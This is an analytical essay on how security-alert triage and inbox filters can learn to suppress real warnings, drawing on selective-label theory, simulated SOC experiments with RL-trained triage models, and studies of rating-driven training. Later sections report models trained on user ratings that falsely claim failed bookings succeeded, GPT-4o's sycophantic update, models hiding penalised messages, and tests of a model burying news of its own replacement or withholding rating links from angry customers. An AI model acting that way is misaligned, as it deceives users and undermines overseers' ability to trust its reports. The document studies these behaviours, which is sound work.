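Even when every label is correct, retraining a model on only the cases it accepted can make it much worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example that works as follows in lending. A lender has two groups of applicants, one with 90% of the total and the other with 10%. All of them would repay, and neither group changes during retraining. The model has a single adjustable number. At zero it accepts everyone, which is the best setting given full information. At any positive value it accepts only the smaller group. Those borrowers all repay, so retraining on them pushes the number as high as it will go, and the lender keeps rejecting 90% of the applicants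 who would repay.

Valdrighi and colleagues suggest training on a worst-case estimate for the rejected cases. In their lending experiments, this performed almost as well as training with every label. But the method requires upper and lower limits on the probability that a rejected applicant would repay, and its guarantee weakens as those limits widen. The limits would be wide for alerts that nobody has investigated.

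### A year of retraining

The effect can be large. Suppose 500 odd-hours logins arrive every month, 5 of them real. Analysts review the first month's batch and recognise 4 of the 5 real ones, so the model estimates the probability that such an alert is real as $4/500 = 0.008$. This estimate is above the owner's threshold of 0.001 but below the 0.05 implied by the faulty score, so the system starts closing these alerts.

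The organisation discovers 2% of its missed alarms, an average of one every ten months. It records all other closed alerts as benign, including the missed alarms it has not discovered, and the model retrains on everything recorded so far.

| Months of closure | Alerts on record | Recorded as real | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 4.0 | 0.0080 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 4.3 | 0.0022 |
| 6 | 3,500 | 4.6 | 0.0013 |
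| 9 | 5,000 | 4.9 | 0.00098 |
| 12 | 6,500 | 5.2 | 0.0008 |

After a year the estimate has fallen to a tenth of its starting value, although attacks are as common as ever. If the owner now notices that the score leaves out most missed alarms and resets the threshold to the correct 0.001, the model still closes all 500 alerts, because its estimate is 0.0008. The same repair would have worked within the first eight months, when the estimate was still above 0.001. The alerts would have gone back to analysts, and their labels would have raised the estimate again.

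If the closures continue, the estimate approaches the true probability multiplied by the discovery rate, $pd$, which here is 0.0002. A model with the correct threshold closes such alerts when $pd < c/M$, or equivalently when

$$p < \frac{c}{dM}.$$

Leaving displeasure aside, this is the same threshold that the faulty score produced. For alerts that triage already closes, training on its own closures eventually does the same damage as the bad objective, even after someone fixes the objective.

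The estimate therefore depends on the thresholds used in the past. If a second team had the same model and faced the same attacks but used the correct threshold from the start, its analysts would have kept seeing these logins and labelling about four a month as real. Its estimate would have stayed near 0.008.

*Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (2026) proves that demand forecasts drift downward in a similar way. A planner who sees the full demand only when supply covers it, and who mixes those observations into the forecast, ends up aiming below the true average.

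The estimate in the table drifts only because the team files unreviewed alerts as benign. If the team left them out of training, the estimate would stay at about 0.008 and a later repair would work. But the model would then rely indefinitely on one month of evidence, which can easily mislead when attacks are rarer. If attacks arrived at random, averaging one a month instead of five, and analysts recognised 80% of them, the month of review would find no attacks about 45% of the time.

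### Human labels also miss rare cases

The analysts in this example missed one real alert in five, and experiments suggest that such errors become more common as real cases become rarer. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2005 by asking people to search for a target. When they cut the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

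The odd-hours logins are also real 1% of the time. If analysts missed 30% of the real ones, the first estimate would be 0.007 instead of 0.008, and it would fall below the owner's threshold after eight months instead of nine. Human error pushes the labels in the same direction as the closures, but much less strongly, because analysts would still label 70% of the real alerts they see correctly, while the organisation learns about only 2% of the real alerts that triage closes.

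Later research supports the effect and complicates it. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people shifted strongly towards answering "absent", by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may indicate publication bias. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to lapses of attention.

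Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every search whether they had been right, probably because a long run of "correct, nothing there" reinforces the expectation of finding nothing. Without feedback, the shift reverses in some tasks where people sort items into categories, and they apply the rare label more freely as real examples become scarce. Analysts rarely get an immediate answer about each alert, and judging one is arguably more like sorting than like searching a picture, so the laboratory figures may overstate their bias. The alarm experiment described earlier may have found no clear effect because 14% of its alarms were real, whereas most of the rare-target conditions in the meta-analysis had rates between 2% and 5%.

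### When missed alarms come to light

Some missed alarms are discovered because somebody notices the harm. In payment fraud, for example, the cardholder loses money and so has a reason to complain. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured how long compromised cards in a working fraud system stayed unblocked after the first fraud. Only 1% were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day, but a large majority were blocked within a week to ten days. These figures leave out frauds that nobody noticed. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that customers rarely check their card statements.

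Fraud systems can use these late reports directly. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that combines two classifiers, one trained on investigators' verdicts about recent alerts and the other on later labels, which can cover payments that never raised an alert. Fraud systems also treat a lack of reports as evidence that a payment was genuine. According to *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024), most genuine payments get that label only after a fixed period has passed. This resembles labeling closed alerts as benign, but it does less harm when customers report most frauds before the period ends.

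According to the retraining formula, a model with the correct threshold starts escalating the odd-hours logins again if $pd$ settles above 0.001. Since $p$ is 0.01, the organisation has to discover more than 10% of its misses. If the score is still faulty, $d$ affects both the estimate and the threshold, and the required discovery rate rises to about 32%. Rarer attacks require a higher rate even with the correct threshold. If one alert in 500 is real, the organisation has to discover over half of its misses.

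Other detectors can raise the discovery rate if they pick up attacks from different evidence and their warnings don't pass through the same filter. Someone also has to connect each discovery to the alert that triage closed, or that alert will stay labelled "benign". Independent reports help in Ensign and colleagues' policing model. When crimes reported by residents get the same weight as crimes found by patrols, the model sends about 60% of patrols to the busier Oakland district instead of 100%. The correct share is 57%. That result assumes that residents report crime in proportion to its true rate. In security, victims and other tools may well miss the same intrusions that are hardest for triage to recognise.

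Discoveries also have to arrive in time. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the wait for a true label the "blind period" and puts it at days or weeks for card fraud, but months or years in some clinical settings. If no discoveries came in, the estimate for the odd-hours logins would fall below 0.001 after eight months. Enough later discoveries could raise it again, but the attacks in between would have gone unseen. When outside discovery is too rare or too slow, people have to supply the missing labels by reviewing some of the closed alerts. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) proposes limiting how far below the threshold such checks go, to control their cost.

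## Experiments that trained and tested triage models on security alerts

In a working security centre, nobody knows what caused most of the closed alerts. A simulation avoids this problem because its builders planted the attacks and can look up what happened to each one. Canale used a simulated company to test language models on triage, then trained a small model with a reward that favours closing uncertain alerts.

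### The simulated company

Canale based the simulated company on what Google has published about its own systems. It has 200 staff, 343 managed devices and 23 services running on 166 machines, and it produces about 415,000 log events a day. He wrote 26 types of attack, including one in which an account logs in from Zurich and then from São Paulo 40 minutes later, and another in which an engineer uses emergency privileges when there is no emergency. The simulator also generates legitimate activity that looks similar, such as engineers using the same privileges during a real incident.

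Detection rules and statistical baselines turn the events into signals. A step called fusion then adds up the signals about each person, machine or service and raises an alert when the combined risk is high enough. The language model receives only these alerts.

Canale counts an attack as lost only if it had at least one alert before triage and has none afterwards.

### What untrained models closed

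The first test covered two simulated days with 73 attacks, 39 of which had at least one alert. Canale gave the alerts to two of Google's models, the small Gemini flash-lite and the larger Gemini 4, without training either for triage. He also tested a version of Gemini 4 that could look up further events.

| Triage | False alarms a day | Attack alerts closed | Attacks lost | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
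| None | 32.7 | – | – | 0.53 |
| Gemini flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 | 0.41 |

The first two set-ups removed about 90% of the false alarms, but also 44% and 31% of the attacks that fusion had detected. No answer cited an event that wasn't in the alert, so invented evidence doesn't explain the losses. The prompt may explain some of them, because it includes a warning that legitimate activity often looks suspicious, with examples, but nothing about how bad a missed attack would be.

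A simple cut-off would have done about as well as the version with search tools. Analysts who read the fusion alerts from the highest risk downwards, and stopped at ten false alarms a day, would have found 41% of the attacks without a language model. (This slightly flatters the cut-off, because Canale used the true labels to place it.)

Tsegai and colleagues tested another model on other data and found a similar tendency to close alerts. Their benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded network activity. An agent starts with one alert and must search the logs for anything else it needs. They ran five agent designs, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, on the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks.

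The five designs wrongly closed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. Their published scores imply that they wrongly escalated only about 1 to 69 of the 1,022 harmless alerts (at most 7%). In one design, the agent checked its own work by writing and answering verification questions before settling on a verdict, but this step corrected 25 decisions and made 132 correct ones wrong. Four of the five designs also found fewer records before closing alerts than before escalating them.

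These miss rates show how readily the agents close alerts, but they don't reliably indicate how many attacks would go unnoticed. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false escalations. Nearly all the attack alerts came from someone guessing directory names or scanning a WordPress site. Many analysts would consider this background noise, and escalating one alert from a scan could be enough to reveal the rest.

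Tsegai and colleagues also built their own system, AIDA, in which one agent investigates, a second challenges its conclusion and a third decides. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Its instructions state that missing an attack is far worse than escalating an alert needlessly, and that a search that finds nothing is not evidence that an alert is harmless. On a sample of 300 alerts, the investigating agent alone caught 93% of the attacks. The instructions may therefore account for much of the improvement, although this agent also recorded its evidence differently from the original five. AIDA did worst on the rarest attacks, missing four of the five attack alerts that didn't come from web scanning.

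### A reward that favours closing below 40%

None of these models had been trained with a reward for triage. To test the effect of such a reward, Canale trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in two stages. In the supervised stage, the model learned to reproduce the correct answers to labelled alerts from ten simulated periods over one epoch, or a single pass through the examples.

The second stage used reinforcement learning, with a method called GRPO. The model answers the same alert eight times, and the training program scores every answer. It then makes answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The score for a verdict depends on what was behind the alert:

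| Verdict | False alarm | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Benign (closes the alert) | +1 | −1 |
| Needs review | 0 | +0.5 |
| Malicious | −0.5 | +1 |

This looks strict, because closing an attack earns the lowest score in the table. But suppose the model thinks an alert has probability $p$ of being an attack. The average score for closing it is $(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$, and the average score for sending it to review is $0.5p$. Closing scores better when

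$$1 - 2p > 0.5p, \quad \text{or} \quad p < 0.4.$$

Calling the alert malicious earns $1.5p - 0.5$ on average, which beats a review only when $p$ is above 0.5. It therefore leaves the closing threshold at 0.4, and "needs review" is the best answer only between 0.4 and 0.5. (The reward also had smaller terms for citing the right evidence, which this calculation leaves out.)

In the threshold formula $c/M$, the reward weights a missed attack only 2.5 times as heavily as a review, while the owner in the earlier example weighted it 1,000 times as heavily. The training program counts every miss, and the threshold is high only because the penalty for a miss is small. In the earlier example, the score was too lenient because the organisation discovered so few of its misses.

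### Results on attacks withheld from training

Canale withheld ten of the 26 attack types from training. Alerts from four of the withheld types reached the triage stage, and he tested the models on all 83 of those alerts, along with 170 alerts from familiar attack types and 159 false alarms. Every reinforcement-learning run started from the same model, which had been trained for one epoch.

| Model | Familiar attack alerts closed (of 170) | Withheld-type attack alerts closed (of 83) | False alarms closed (of 159) |
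|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one epoch | 18 (11%) | 30 (36%) | 142 (89%) |
| Supervised, two epochs | 4 (2%) | 11 (13%) | 141 (89%) |
| Reinforcement learning, run 1 | 57 (34%) | 71 (86%) | 157 (99%) |
| Run 2 | 24 (14%) | 47 (57%) | 151 (95%) |
| Run 3 | 29 (17%) | 56 (67%) | 150 (94%) |
| With a penalty for drifting from the starting model | 29 (17%) | 59 (71%) | 151 (95%) |
| Run 2, fivefold penalty for closing an attack | 23 (14%) | 36 (43%) | 153 (96%) |
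| Run 3, fivefold penalty for closing an attack | 30 (18%) | 58 (70%) | 153 (96%) |

All six runs closed more false alarms than the starting model, but they also closed more attacks, both of the types used in training and of the types withheld from it. A second epoch of supervised training instead cut wrongful closures of the withheld types from 36% to 13%, while the model closed almost the same number of false alarms. Reducing noise therefore did not require closing more attacks.

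Canale hypothesizes that reinforcement learning taught the model to close alerts below the 0.4 threshold, and that the model gave unfamiliar attacks the lowest probabilities. He couldn't check this directly because the trained models output a confidence of 0.9 with every answer, copying the value in their supervised training examples.

The counts in the table make the hypothesis harder to accept as it stands. Run 1 closed 39 more attack alerts of familiar types than the starting model, and 15 more false alarms. Each extra false alarm closed gains at most 1.5 points and each extra attack closed loses at least 1.5, so the new closures gained at most 22.5 points and lost at least 58.5, before counting the withheld types. Run 3 and the run with the drift penalty also lost more than they gained, and run 2 roughly broke even. A model that exploits a flawed reward should score higher on it, but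 these extra closures mostly lowered the score on new alerts. This looks more like training that transferred badly than like reward hacking.

The result on withheld types also depends heavily on one attack, emergency access without an incident, which accounts for 56 of the 83 alerts. The one-epoch model closed 25 of those 56 and the two-epoch model closed 10, compared with 41 to 55 in the reinforcement-learning runs that kept the original penalty. The prompt names emergency access during incidents as a common legitimate activity, and the training data for a model trained without the malicious version probably contained only innocent examples. Such a model therefore had good reason to classify these alerts as harmless.

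### The opposite result with every type in training

When training included every attack type, reinforcement learning reduced the share of attack alerts the model wrongly closed. The supervised model closed 27% of 186 attack alerts in new simulated periods, and 16% after reinforcement learning. The share of false alarms it closed fell from 98% to 97%. Gemini flash-lite closed 45% of the same attack alerts.

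This was a single run, but it shows that this reward doesn't always make a model close more attacks. Canale suggests that reinforcement learning moves the model towards a closure rate that the reward favours, whether it starts above or below that rate, though he doesn't claim that the runs establish this. On familiar types, the other runs rose from 11% to between 14% and 34%, so this run's 16% is within the range of their final rates.

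There were also very few effective updates. If all eight answers to an alert earn the same score, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from them. This was usually the case after supervised training, and only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups of answers in each run of the withheld-types test changed the model, so a handful of unusual alerts could have had a large influence on a run.

The simulation's base rate is another reason for caution, since attacks caused 57% of the training alerts, whereas about one in 10,000 alerts at the Illinois centre was connected to a successful attack. At a rate like that, a model with accurate probabilities would give nearly every alert an attack probability below 0.4, and the reward would favour closing almost all of them. The simulation can't show whether training would have that effect. Canale is the sole author, and he trained and tested the models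 on data from the same simulator. He has published the code and results, but no independent replication of the reinforcement-learning test seems to have appeared.

### Why a fivefold penalty made little difference

As a possible fix, Canale repeated two of the runs with the penalty for closing an attack raised from 1 to 5, which lowers the closing threshold from 0.4 to about 0.15. Wrongful closures of withheld types fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose slightly in the other, from 67% to 70%.

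GRPO's scoring method explains part of this. The training program doesn't use the reward directly. It subtracts the group's average reward $\bar r$ from each answer's reward $r_i$, and divides by the group's standard deviation $s$, a measure of how widely the rewards vary:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}.$$

The result $A_i$, called the advantage, determines how strongly the program encourages or discourages the answer.

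Suppose the alert is an attack, and the model answers "needs review" seven times and closes it once. With the original penalty, the closure scores 1.31 below the group's average and the standard deviation is 0.53, so its advantage is about −2.47. With the fivefold penalty, the closure scores 4.81 below the average, but the standard deviation rises to 1.94, so the advantage is still about −2.47 and the larger penalty has no effect.

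The same cancellation happens on false alarms. If a group contains only closures and reviews, the program encourages closing a false alarm exactly as strongly as it discourages closing an attack. If the model can't tell false alarms from attacks, such groups push it towards closing whenever fewer than half of these alerts are attacks, so training follows neither the 0.4 nor the 0.15 threshold.

The size of the penalty can matter when a group contains all three verdicts. For example, if a group responds to an attack with six "malicious" verdicts, one review and one closure, the larger penalty raises the review's advantage from −0.27 to +0.15, so training begins to encourage reviews. But few groups had any effect on the model, and even fewer can have contained all three verdicts. Canale concludes that a proper test would have to change which outcome the reward prefers, because changing the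 size of the penalty barely alters the training signal.

### Unseen attacks without a reward for closing

A model can miss new kinds of attack even when nobody rewards it for closing alerts. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, studied detectors that screen web requests and pass suspicious ones to a slower, more careful stage. They withheld one family of attacks at a time from training and allowed each detector to escalate 5% of harmless requests.

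Path traversal, in which an attacker manipulates a file path to reach files that should be off limits, was the hardest attack family to recognise without examples. A detector based on the language model ModernBERT escalated 99.8% of these attacks when its training included path traversal, but only 55.4% of the same requests when it didn't. A simpler model based on short character sequences fell from 97.3% to 2.1%. A standard set of hand-written web security rules, which doesn't learn from attack examples, escalated at least 81% of the attacks in every family.

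This experiment measured the probabilities that Canale couldn't see. Across ten training runs, ModernBERT gave between 37% and 60% of the withheld path-traversal attacks a probability below 0.05. This result supports the part of his hypothesis about unfamiliar attacks. It also suggests another reason a fivefold penalty might fail, since an attack rated below 0.05 is below a threshold of 0.15 as well as one of 0.4.

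The ten runs differed only in their random seed or in small variations in the hardware's calculations. All of them caught at least 98.4% of the known attacks, but they escalated anywhere from 50% to 81% of the withheld ones. The wide spread among Canale's six runs therefore needn't come from the reward. All six moved in the same direction, which is better evidence of the reward's effect, but that evidence would be stronger if the runs had started from several supervised models instead of one.

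### Rules tuned to suppress known noise

Canale's simulation also includes a more ordinary way of reducing noise, based on the exceptions security teams often write for rules that keep going off during normal work. His tuned rules learn which rules fire on which people and machines during harmless activity, and suppress those combinations. He settled the rules and exceptions using 16 attack types, then wrote the other ten.

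The tuned rules detected 85% of attacks of the first 16 types, but only 22% of the later ten. His complete system combines these rules with behavioural baselines, fusion and a language model, but its recall was still only 0.17 on the later types (14 of 81 attacks), compared with 0.88 on the types used for tuning (113 of 128). Recall was the same without Gemini 4, so the model did not cause the difference. Three further simulated periods gave similar results, with recall of 0.84 on the tuning types and 0.19 on the others before any language model processed the alerts.

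Most of this gap must come from rules that never covered the new attacks, because suppression can explain only part of it. Tuning reduced the rules' false alarms from 4,310 to 62 a day and lowered their overall recall from 0.69 to 0.60. Ten of the 26 types were new, so even if the entire drop in recall had come from them, the untuned rules would have detected fewer than half of those attacks. Three of the new types, for example, involve copying large amounts of data, which shows up in a single log. Every method that stayed within ten false alarms a day missed them. When Canale added baselines for the usual volume of data in those logs, the baselines caught 29 of 39 such attacks with no additional false alarms, though he designed them after seeing the gap.

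### A fixed limit on what the model may close

Canale's recommended system uses the stricter closing policy described earlier, under which the model can close an alert only if its confidence is at least 0.9 and the risk score is below 0.9. Riskier alerts bypass the model and go to analysts, as do rare and severe signals. The system also spreads risk between linked people, machines and services, so one attack often raises several alerts.

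He first tested it on three simulated periods containing 209 attacks. The detection stage raised alerts on 127 of them. Of those, 102 would have reached an analyst regardless of the model's answer, so only 25 depended on its verdict.

| Model at the end of the system | False alarms a day | Attacks lost (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | – |
| Gemini 4 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Gemini flash-lite | 11.1 | 1 |
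| Small model, supervised for one epoch | 2.2 | 15 |
| Small model after reinforcement learning | 7.5 | 4 |
| Small model, supervised for two epochs | 10.2 | 0 |

Gemini 4 removed two thirds of the false alarms without losing an attack, but it lost four attacks in three later periods. The fixed limit worked less well for the small models because they reported a confidence of 0.9 on every answer and so always met the confidence requirement. Only the rules that bypassed the model could keep these models from losing an attack.

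The policy only partly explained Gemini 4's better performance. When Canale replayed the model's answers without the limits on closing, the model lost four of the 127 detected attacks and let through 3.3 false alarms a day. Adding the limits saved those four attacks but let through 2.5 more false alarms a day. Better detection made a larger difference. In one simulated period, Gemini 4 kept 37% of the attacks with alerts from the simpler fusion method and 67% with alerts from the linked version, at the same rate of false alarms. With the linked version, it still closed 109 alerts that showed attack events over the three periods, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.

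Canale applied the same confidence and risk limits to the simpler fusion method, where attacks had fewer spare alerts. With the limits, flash-lite still lost 11 of the 39 detected attacks, compared with 17 without them, and false alarms rose from 2.7 to 7.3 a day. Limits on closing alerts could not have helped with the 82 attacks in the three-period test that never raised an alert, 67 of which were of the ten newer types.

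## Experiments and products that reward user satisfaction or a quiet inbox

Canale's simulation included the correct answers, but a product in daily use doesn't have them, so its makers often count users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or record which messages users open. A workload count penalises every escalation equally, whereas ratings penalise only the escalations that people dislike. A filter rewarded with ratings can therefore do well by passing on welcome messages and hiding unwelcome ones. The inbox still looks useful, and users can't rate the warnings that were hidden from them.

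Ratings also have a ceiling. Suppose a thumbs-up scores +1, a thumbs-down scores −1 and a hidden message scores 0. Suppose too that users are perfectly fair, and approve of every real warning and disapprove of every false one. An alert with probability $p$ of being real then earns, on average,

$$p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$$

if the filter shows it. Hiding it scores better whenever $p$ is below 0.5, although the owner in the earlier example wanted a threshold of 0.001. The gap is so wide because a thumbs-up for a warning that saves a month of work counts no more than a thumbs-up for a lunch menu. If users also dislike bad news, which the earlier threshold formula treated as an extra cost, the threshold rises further.

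### Training on simulated users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns from ratings like these. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, which talked with users played by other language models. The simulated users rated its replies from 1 to 10. The top-rated sixteenth of the conversations stood in for thumbs-up ratings and the bottom sixteenth for thumbs-down. Training made replies like those in the top group more likely and replies like those in the bottom group less likely, then the cycle repeated with new conversations.

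One of their four settings resembles alert triage. A user asks the model to book something, and the booking tool returns an error that only the model can see. Users tended to give low ratings when the model reported the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded or carried on as if nothing had failed. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Any user would have wanted to know about the error, but the model learned to withhold it because users couldn't give a low rating for a failure they didn't know about.

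In another setting, users told the model about temptations such as gambling or theft. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and gave nearly everyone else proper advice. It identified them from background notes that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even in a variant where the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, the model learned to encourage the users who liked red.

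Behaviour aimed at so few people is hard to find by sampling. If a model misleads all of the 2% and nobody else, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no misled user. A filter trained on ratings might likewise withhold security warnings only from the few managers who rate them poorly. This is an inference, because Williams and colleagues trained a model to write replies, not to choose which messages to show.

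The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, did little to stop the harmful encouragement. It improved the model's scores on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy), so the model looked safer than it was. They also used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to discourage users from booking instead. The second model missed much of this subtler behaviour, even though its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

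The experiment shows that ratings can teach a model to withhold bad news, but not how often this happens in practice. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails, but they got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one about three times the size of the Llama model. They had no real users, though they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead human evaluators.

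### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem with real users in 2025. It began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and started reversing it on April 28 because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

Ratings were one of several suspected causes. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, changes to memory, and fresher data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This was OpenAI's own early assessment, and it didn't report a comparison that removed only the ratings,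 so outsiders can't tell how much they contributed.

Most of the checks before launch missed the problem. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares the results, and those users liked it. This test relied on ratings, preferences and usage, so it had the same weakness as the new reward. If people enjoy flattery, a model trained to please them will also do well in a test of whether users like it.

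The least formal check came closest to catching the problem. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users who had tried it were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI recognised the problem within three days of starting the rollout, partly because users and staff could see the flattery in the answers. A filter that hid unwelcome warnings would produce no such evidence, and its users might like receiving fewer warnings. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with harms that users eventually recognise.

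### How much sycophancy comes from ratings

Sycophancy can develop without a reward from users. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests to measure it at successive stages of training in three open models. A model first learns to imitate example answers, then goes through preference training, which uses pairs of answers marked as better and worse. By the end of the imitation stage, sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one model, the share of answers that echoed the user's opinions rose much more in a later stage, from 82% to 94%, when developers rewarded answers that a program could check.

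*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives preference training a larger role in sycophancy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains one model to predict which answers people prefer, then rewards a second model for producing them. The paper shows that if raters favour answers that accept their premises, the first model can learn to score agreement highly, and the second then learns to agree more, even with false premises. The proposed remedy keeps sycophancy from rising above its level in the starting model. Based on the figures from Yang, Zehr and colleagues, most of the sycophancy would remain.

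Both accounts can be right, because the theory applies only when raters reward agreement, and some preference datasets may reward it more than others. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes earlier evidence on models without preference training as mixed, and cites work that found preference data rewarding answers that protect a user's self-image. Neither account undermines the booking result, where the same model changed its behaviour after training on ratings. But a buyer can't assume that a triage model won't tell people what they want to hear just because its maker never trained it on users' ratings.

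### What Gmail's Priority Inbox predicted

A mail filter that learns from what people do with their mail can bury a warning even without any ratings. Google launched one such filter, Priority Inbox, in August 2010. It moved mail it classified as important to the top. In *Email overload?*, which introduced the filter, Aberdeen (2010) wrote that Google's own staff received hundreds and sometimes thousands of messages a day.

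Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, in *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, explain how it decided. The filter estimated the probability $p$ that a user would act on a message within a window that closed some days after delivery. Opening the message counted as acting on it, as did replying to it or correcting the filter by hand. Each message then gave the model an error to learn from:

$$e = \begin{cases} 1-p & \text{if the user acted within the window,} \\ -p & \text{if the user had a chance to see it but did not act,} \\ 0 & \text{if there was no such chance, or the action fell outside the window.} \end{cases}$$

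A positive error raised the rank of similar messages and a negative one lowered it. The formula has no term for the possible harm of ignoring a message. If a user opens 70% of lunch invitations and 5% of automated security warnings, the invitations rank higher, even if one warning in a hundred concerns a break-in.

Some warnings are especially likely to rank low. The filter's ranking depended partly on the share of a sender's mail that the recipient reads. If a monitoring tool sends 99 false alarms, the recipient may stop opening them, and the filter may then rank the hundredth alert low even if it is real. An outside researcher who writes to report a data leak has no history with the recipient that would raise the message's rank. A notice that a security certificate expires in two months may prompt no action until the window has closed. People may also put off opening unwelcome news, and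 the filter can't distinguish reluctance from lack of interest.

The filter's ranking also influenced the behaviour it learned from. Its predictions were 2 or 3% more accurate for people who actively used Priority Inbox, which Aberdeen and colleagues attribute to presentation bias, where the arrangement of mail affects what people do with it. They judged whether someone had a chance to see a message partly by when that person was last active in Gmail. A message far down the list may therefore have counted as seen and ignored even if the user never scrolled to it, much as a closed alert can be filed as benign.

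Each user also had a personal threshold for what counted as important, which moved if they kept marking messages as important or kept marking them as unimportant. Google's engineers left this partly to users because people disagreed about whether missing an important message was worse than having an unimportant one flagged. This was sensible for personal mail, but in an organisation the person who wants a quieter inbox may not be the one harmed by a missed warning.

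On a control group, the filter was right about 80% of the time by its own definition, and its false negative rate was three to four times its false positive rate. If half of all mail were important by that definition, the filter would have ranked about 30% of important messages as unimportant. Aberdeen and colleagues argue that many of these weren't real mistakes, because people also open mail that they know is unimportant. On 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand, personal models and thresholds cut the error rate from 45% to 31%, but this measure leaves out buried messages that nobody found.

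Google employees who used Priority Inbox spent 6% less time reading mail than colleagues with similar volumes, and 13% less time on unimportant mail. Priority Inbox left every message in the inbox, where users could still find it, so ranking a message low was much less harmful than closing an alert. However, users also became more confident about archiving or deleting mail in bulk, and archiving the lower section unread effectively closes any warning in it.

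Inbox and notification assistants built since then may use other targets. For example, a language model can sort mail by a user's written preferences without predicting what they will open.

### Tests in which language models sort mail

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a message filter on its users' satisfaction. In the closest tests, researchers write an incentive into the instructions of an already trained model and record how it sorts mail.

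In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) gave six leading models an inbox of 20 messages and the preferences of a fictional product manager. For each message, the model could forward it, flag it as urgent, draft a reply or archive it. The researchers also told the model that messages on one topic, such as billing complaints, counted against its performance metric. Their instructions ranged from an explicit ban on manipulation to explicit permission for it.

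The main measure, the suppression rate, was the share of important messages on the penalised topic that the model failed to forward or flag, minus the same share for other important messages. If a model held back 30% of important billing complaints, the penalised topic, and 5% of other important messages, its suppression rate was 0.25. When the instructions permitted manipulation, four of the six models exceeded 0.25. Claude stayed at zero under nearly every set of instructions, including those that permitted manipulation.

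These results show that several current models will hide important messages on a topic when their instructions penalise that topic and permit manipulation, but not that a model would learn to do so from ratings. The suppression depended much more on how the instructions treated manipulation than on how many of the 20 messages were on the penalised topic. A company could therefore reduce this kind of suppression by changing the prompt, but a habit learned in training might persist under any prompt.

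*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested whether a model would hide news that reflected badly on itself. The model acted as an email assistant that marked each message "read" or "ignore". In one message, a colleague recommended replacing an assistant with a better one. The assistant to be replaced was the email assistant in half the tests and a Slack assistant in the other half. The messages were otherwise comparable, so if the model marked the one about the email assistant "ignore" more often, the likely reason was that it concerned the model's own replacement.

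In another of the eight tests, a customer service model had to send every customer, friendly or furious, a link for rating its performance. The model could raise its average rating by not sending the link to the furious customers. A triage system can protect its score in the same way by closing an unwelcome alert before anyone sees it.

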